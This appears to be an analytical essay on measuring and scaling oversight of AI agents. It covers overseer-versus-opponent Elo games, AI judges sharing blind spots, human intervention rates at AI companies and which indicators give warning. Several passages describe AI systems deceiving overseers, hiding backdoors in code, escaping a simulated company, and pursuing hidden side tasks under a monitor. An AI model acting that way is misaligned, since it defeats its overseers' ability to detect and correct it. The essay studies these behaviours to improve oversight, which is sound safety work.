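Many plans for controlling very capable AI rely on weaker but trusted systems to supervise stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of success changes with the gap in ability. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent. From the results, they gave each model two Elo ratings, the kind that chess players have, one for each role. The overseer's chance of winning is

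$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

where *E_G* is the overseer's rating and *E_H* is the opponent's. Equal ratings give an even chance, and an overseer rated 400 points lower wins one game in 11. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They then checked how much a model's skill in each role rose with its general rating.

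| Game | The overseer's job | As general ability rises | Oversight succeeds at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters hardly change | 51.7 percent |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | Both improve, overseers faster | 13.5 percent |
| Backdoor Code | Find a harmful function hidden in a program | Both improve, opponents faster | 10.0 percent |
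| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Overseers improve, opponents hardly change | 9.4 percent |

The result for debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

The percentages are calculated from the fitted trends, not measured in games at that gap. They also assume that the overseers use the best number of steps in *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Each step is easier than a single large jump, but every step has to succeed. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, but the real opponent is 400 points more able. A single step then has a 50 percent chance of success. With one model in between, each of the two steps has a 76 percent chance, and both succeed 58 percent of the time, a small improvement.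 With three steps, each has an 82 percent chance, but the chance that all three succeed falls to 56 percent.

The trends also show that oversight can get better or worse while the gap in general ability stays the same. Suppose overseer and opponent both gain 200 points of general ability, and each point raises the opponent's skill at the game by one point but the overseer's by only half a point. The gap in general ability hasn't changed, but an overseer that used to win half its games now wins 36 percent. AI could therefore stay within a limit on how smart it may become relative to people while oversight got worse. In a game like debate, where judges gain more skill than debaters from each point of general ability, oversight would get better.

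The games were simple, and Engels and colleagues told the opponents to deceive instead of studying models that had learned to deceive. In Backdoor Code, more capable opponents did better mainly because their programs worked more often. When the programs worked, the overseer was no less likely to find the hidden function than it was with less capable opponents. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of the risk from current models. Researchers could apply the method to those models, but they would need a better measure of general ability than Chatbot Arena, whose ratings partly reflect which style of answer people like.

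### Overseers that make the same mistakes

The worked example showed how much depends on whether AI reviewers share the agents' blind spots. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions from 14 fields. Each judge decided whether an answer was right without seeing the correct one.

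To measure how similar two models are, Goel and colleagues compared their answers to multiple-choice versions of the questions and subtracted the agreement expected by chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions, so frequent agreement between good models is weak evidence that they are similar. The remaining similarity correlated strongly with the scores that judges gave, at 0.84 on average. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, because models similar to a good judge tend to be more accurate. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, depending on the judge.

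In one case, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, acting as judge, accepted 71 percent of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67 percent of those from Meta's larger Llama model. But the small Qwen model had answered only 41 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and Llama 51 percent. If the two were about as accurate in their written answers, the judge caught at most 49 percent of the small Qwen model's errors, because it rejected 29 percent of the answers when 59 percent were wrong. By the same calculation, it caught at most 67 percent of Llama's errors. At these rates, AI reviewers checking all 20,000 actions in the worked example would let about 102 and 65 harmful actions through, respectively.

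Like Kim and colleagues in the leaderboard study described earlier, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Judging exam answers differs from spotting a harmful action, though, and a reviewer with test results or logs doesn't have to rely on its own knowledge.

Shared blind spots can also hide the size of the problem from the people in charge. Suppose two reviewers each find 140 of the 200 harmful actions. If their errors are independent, they will find 98 of the same ones. From these three numbers alone, an analyst can estimate the total as 140 × 140 ÷ 98, which is 200. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish appear in a second. But if the reviewers have similar blind spots and find 130 of the same actions, the estimate is only 151. The analyst would conclude that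 both reviewers had missed about one harmful action, when the true number is 50.

Newer work measures detection in conditions closer to real use. In an experiment that METR summarized in February 2026, an agent worked on a software task while pursuing a different one, and a second model reviewed its actions and tried to flag the extra task. METR compared agents and monitors of different strengths and tested how much reading the agent's reasoning helped the monitor. A company could use this design to find the detection rate for each agent and monitor pair it runs.

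A model's reasoning may become less useful as evidence. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a September essay in which Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this reasoning is "progressively diminishing". Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit how fast AI can progress. If he is right, a detection rate that a company measured on last year's models will be too high for this year's.

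### How often people still step in

The best public figures on the amount of AI work come from the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor in its research organization in mid-August 2026. Until June, the agents' total running time was less than the total human working time.

Assuming an eight-hour workday, these figures mean the agents ran for about 25 hours for each day that a person worked. If everyone spent two hours a day checking agents, they would have less than five minutes for each hour of agent work. Before June, the same two hours would have allowed more than 15 minutes. OpenAI doesn't report how much time its staff actually spend checking agents, so the comparison between agent work and human oversight is incomplete.

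Kahn describes the 3.1 figure as days of research output, but it measures running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that the additional running time produces equally large gains in research. For oversight, however, running time is in one respect the better measure, because an agent that achieves nothing useful can still do harm.

People also remain involved in individual tasks. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

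Google DeepMind reported a similar kind of figure in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that AI leads, which is 26 percent according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's measurements. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company worries about AI moving from collaborating with people to making consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take.

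We can't rank the three companies by these figures, because one is for tasks, one for code changes and one for research work. Percentages also don't show growth in volume. If a company makes 10,000 code changes a month and people contribute to 88 percent of them, 1,200 have no human contribution. If the total then triples and the percentage falls to 80, 6,000 have none, five times as many as before.

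A more serious problem is that human involvement is not the same as oversight. Someone may help a stuck agent without looking for anything harmful, or may check finished code carefully and change nothing. If the intervention rate falls, the agents could have become more reliable, or people could have stopped checking the agents' work. To find out which, a company would have to plant known faults in that work and see how many its staff find.

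### Anthropic's pace and its threshold

On the AI side of the comparison, METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached this estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI.

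The main evidence is that scores on Anthropic's own capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

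Faster progress leaves less time to improve oversight between one generation of models and the next. Engels and colleagues give a formula for a related risk. If each generation has the same chance *p* of permanently escaping control, and a new one arrives every *τ* months, the chance that people are still in control after *t* months is

$$P(t) = (1-p)^{t/\tau}$$

If *p* were 10 percent, as an illustration, this chance would fall to one half after about 6.6 generations. That is about 40 months if a generation arrives every six months, and about 20 if one arrives every three, even if people check each generation equally well. They could offset the faster pace by reducing *p* to about 5 percent.

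METR's estimate also bears on a formal threshold for AI-accelerated progress in Anthropic's safety policy. In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the overall factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

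METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic had METR remove some evidence, explaining that it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

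A precise threshold settles little when the measurement is imprecise, as the dispute over 1.97 shows. The range of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values below the threshold of two and values well above it, so a rule would have to specify in advance which end counts. If the upper end has to stay below two, the company must act while it is still uncertain whether it has crossed the threshold. If the company must act only once the lower end exceeds two, it may continue until the evidence is overwhelming, which could take several more generations of models.

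Outsiders also see the acceleration late. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could be explained by one jump followed by the old rate of progress. Including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made that explanation much harder to defend.

### Which measures give a warning

Growth in computing capacity is the earliest sign that there will be more AI work to check, because companies must order and install chips before agents can run on them. Wheatley reports that Anthropic considers computing capacity among the inputs to AI research that outsiders can verify most easily. But more chips can also increase the capacity to check that work, because the AI systems that check other AI systems run on chips too. The Next Web reports that OpenAI uses an additional 20 percent of computing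 for safety monitoring.

Training compute can be a misleading measure of a model's capability. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish has disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and in many cases far fewer. A rule that applied only to training runs above that size could miss some of the most capable models.

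A total can also hide what the chips are doing. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, then its most capable model, for security reasons. This was one of the strictest safety measures the company had taken. In the following week, the computing used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2 percent, while the computing used on other models rose by 17.2 percent. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent, so an inspector who watched only the total would hardly have noticed the restriction.

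Economic output is a lagging indicator, but it shows how much AI work customers have come to rely on, which affects how much damage undetected errors could do. Revenue figures are available sooner than GDP. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. But revenue leaves out the agents that AI companies run for themselves. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of computing a day in August, at the prices customers pay, and none of it counted as revenue. Those agents help to build the next models, so they are among the most important to oversee.

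The number of problems solved gives some indication of the difficulty of the work people have to check, but it can make the burden of checking look larger than it is. Computers can check proofs, so solving conjectures 60 times as fast need not overwhelm anyone. A rise in solved problems is more worrying in fields such as medicine, where people need years to discover that a solution was wrong.

METR's time horizon is a better guide to what overseers will face, because it shows how long a task people could hand over to AI, even if they haven't yet started doing so. People do go on to hand over longer tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* estimates that by May 2026, 70.2 percent of individual users of its coding agent, Codex, had made a request that would take a person more than an hour. Requests that would take more than eight hours grew fastest, though few users had made one.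 Longer tasks are harder to oversee if people check only the finished result, since a mistake in the first hour can affect everything after it. But a time horizon measures only success at a task, so it doesn't capture harm an agent does while completing it.

Tests of groups could help measure the detection rate, a part of oversight that the other measures hardly address. The collective intelligence factor is of little use here because none of its tasks involves catching a deceptive or faulty machine. Experiments on teams of AI agents are more relevant. When Srinivasan and colleagues made one agent responsible for safety, the same models produced much safer programs. Researchers could similarly give teams of human and AI reviewers work with known faults and vary how the teams are organized. The results would apply only to the models tested, so researchers would have to repeat the tests for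 each new generation.

Scores for AI models help estimate the gap in ability between the AI and its overseers. A company can test a model before anyone uses it, so it gets an earlier warning than the public does. The curves that Kaplan published in December 2026 include three models that Anthropic had not released. According to 凤凰网, the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

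Scores also stop working as a warning once models approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI shows this with MMLU, a test of broad knowledge on which GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 86.4 percent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so no model can honestly score much above 93 percent. A reader who followed only MMLU would think that progress had nearly stopped. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with much harder tests, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

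A capability index avoids some of this by adding new benchmarks, but it takes time to show a change of pace. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024. On METR's time horizon, the acceleration was 40 percent and came in October 2024. Researchers could detect either acceleration only after enough later models had followed the new trend. Even a prompt, accurate score doesn't measure how good the overseers are, so a rising score is a reason to test oversight again but doesn't prove that oversight has failed.

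### One shared number or several indicators

Only one of Kaplan's three proposed indicators, the ability of models to evade monitoring, directly concerns the detection rate. The speed-up of AI research shows how long people have before they face a stronger model, and overall capability shows how strong that model might be. None of the three covers how many agents are at work or how many people are available to check them, although Anthropic's September measurements partly fill that gap. According to oaoage, Anthropic intends to share its data with OpenAI and others.

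The main argument for one simple number is that it would help competitors agree. Pachocki wants a measure that allows comparisons between developers and can inform shared safety standards, and he published OpenAI's losses even though this shows its rivals where it stands. Altman, quoted by Mowshowitz, hopes the whole field will agree on common limits. Companies can negotiate over one number more easily than over a collection of tests that each runs differently. They can also extrapolate loss to prepare for a limit before they reach it. Mowshowitz complained in November that Anthropic preferred to test capabilities but had not named a concrete alternative. Kaplan partly answered this complaint in his article four days later.

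Developers who use several indicators also need a rule for combining them, because otherwise they could always point to the one that looks best. Suppose three independent indicators each have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real danger in a given year and a 10 percent chance of giving a false alarm in a safe year. If developers must pause when any indicator gives a warning, they will miss less than 1 percent of real dangers but pause unnecessarily in 27 percent of safe years. If they pause only when all three give one, they will almost never pause unnecessarily but will miss about half of the real dangers.

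The best arrangement would probably use one number to decide when to stop and test, and other evidence to decide whether to continue. Loss could be that number, as long as reinforcement learning had its own trigger. Pachocki's proposal already has this form, since it ties each limit to a milestone in monitoring, but the milestone also needs a number.

Independent testers could plant harmful actions in an agent's ordinary work and count how many the company stops within an hour. If the company stops all 300, the testers can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than about 1 percent of actions of that kind. To show that it misses fewer than one in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 planted actions with no misses. The test would cover only the kinds of harm the testers had thought of, and they would have to repeat it for each new model. But it would measure coverage, detection and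 response time together, and it would count actions, the same unit as the work people have to oversee.
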